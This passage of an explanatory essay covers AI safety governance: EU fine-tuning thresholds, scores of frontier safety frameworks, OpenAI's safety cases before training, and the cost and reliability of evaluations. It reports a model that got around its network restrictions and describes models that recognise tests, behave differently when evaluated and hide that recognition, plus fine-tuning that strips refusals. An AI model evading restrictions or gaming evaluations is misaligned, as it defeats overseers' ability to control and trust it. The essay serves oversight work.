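European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set an indicative threshold for companies that modify another company's model. Such a company takes on a provider's duties for the modified model if the change used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Fine-tuning on 100 examples uses a tiny fraction of that, so a small firm could remove a model's refusals without coming near the threshold. The original developer is then best placed to find the problem, by testing before release how ordinary fine-tuning affects the safeguards.

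*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the written commitments of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Phrases like "we may consider" earn lower marks than firm promises. The companies scored between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%.

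Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Google DeepMind scored 20%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, and the company released version 3 in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues attribute part of DeepMind's lower score to wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Shah and colleagues describe an approach in which DeepMind prepares safeguards based on forecasts of when a model will reach a dangerous threshold. A schedule based on forecasts can give earlier warning than a fixed date, but it depends on the forecast being accurate and would not detect that a model had stopped refusing requests if its capabilities stayed the same.

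The assessment covers only published promises, so a company with thorough but unpublished tests would score low, and one that breaks its promises could score high. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Under California's law, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a promise as vague as testing "from time to time" is hard to violate.

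### Safety cases before training continues

A capable agent can cause damage during training, before any pre-release test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that such a case can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

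The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. They advise developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and to set blocking thresholds for this. They also advise storing records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter later.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, several senior managers would examine each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. To help keep misalignment out of later models, developers should also be able to trace everything they used a misaligned model for, such as writing training data or grading other models' answers.

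OpenAI has since described safety reviews for deployment as well. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to outside users.

Scores from the middle of training may not last. A good refusal score halfway through is weak evidence about the finished model, so the developer has to renew that part of the safety case as training continues. Widely spaced reviews can also miss a brief collapse like the one De Lange and colleagues measured. The reviewers in OpenAI's guidelines work for the company that wants to continue training, so their veto works only if they are willing to use it.

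### Cost, delay and familiar tests

Running the full schedule of seven tests on 50 skills, with 1,000 questions per test and five attempts per question, takes 1.75 million answers for every update. But most skills don't need all seven tests. If only five of the 50 have changed, the developer can run the three basic tests (before, after, and on the released version) on all 50 and the other four only on those five, which takes 850,000 answers. If the questions and settings are the same, the developer can also reuse the previous release's last test as the new "before" test, which reduces the total to 600,000.

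This shortcut is safe for useful skills, but safeguards need the test after further training even when nothing seems to have changed.

Elicitation is usually the most expensive part of an evaluation because it takes skilled people, whereas the recovery training in Sheikh's experiments took at most 20 updates. OpenAI limits its costs by running automated tests on every covered model and reserving "deep dives", such as expert attacks or laboratory studies, for cases that need more evidence. OpenAI's new monitoring is a further safety expense, which Constantin puts at about 20% of compute overhead.

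Delay is a more serious objection, because a developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. In September 2026, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one got around its network restrictions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. But an incident caused that halt, so it is weak evidence of how long scheduled tests take. Stricter safeguards can also delay the tests themselves. In August, OpenAI still had many Astra-related workloads on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety work.

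Developers can avoid some of the delay by testing checkpoints during training, so that only the final confirmation holds up the release. They can also release to a small group first, which makes a mistake easier to reverse. Neither step helps if a rival skips the tests altogether. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that in November OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for industry-wide standards. A company that has already slowed down for caution has a commercial interest in making its rivals do the same, but the argument still holds because a shared rule removes much of the advantage of skipping tests.

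The third objection is that an evaluation becomes less informative the more often a developer runs it. Questions leak into training data, developers adjust their models to the scores they see, and a model may learn to recognise the test and behave differently in it.

New questions solve the first two problems, but their difficulty may differ from that of the old ones, so scores from different years are no longer comparable. An archived checkpoint gets around this, because the evaluator can give both the old model and the new one both sets of questions. The gain that comes only from familiarity is then roughly

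$$(N_{\text{old}}-O_{\text{old}})-(N_{\text{fresh}}-O_{\text{fresh}}),$$

where $N$ and $O$ are the scores of the new and the old model, and the subscripts refer to the old and the fresh questions. If the new model leads by six points on the old questions and by one point on the fresh ones, about five of the six points come from familiarity. The fresh questions have to stay out of training data until the comparison is over, and each set can play this role only once.

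A model that recognises tests in general is harder to evaluate, because it may also recognise new questions as artificial. Evaluators can build tests from recordings of real work, as Ding and colleagues did with coding sessions, and compare the results with the model's behaviour in actual use. The blocking thresholds in OpenAI's guidelines would stop a model from going forward if it recognises tests too often. But a model that had learned to hide this recognition would pass, so evaluators have to check a low recognition rate under more than one set of conditions.
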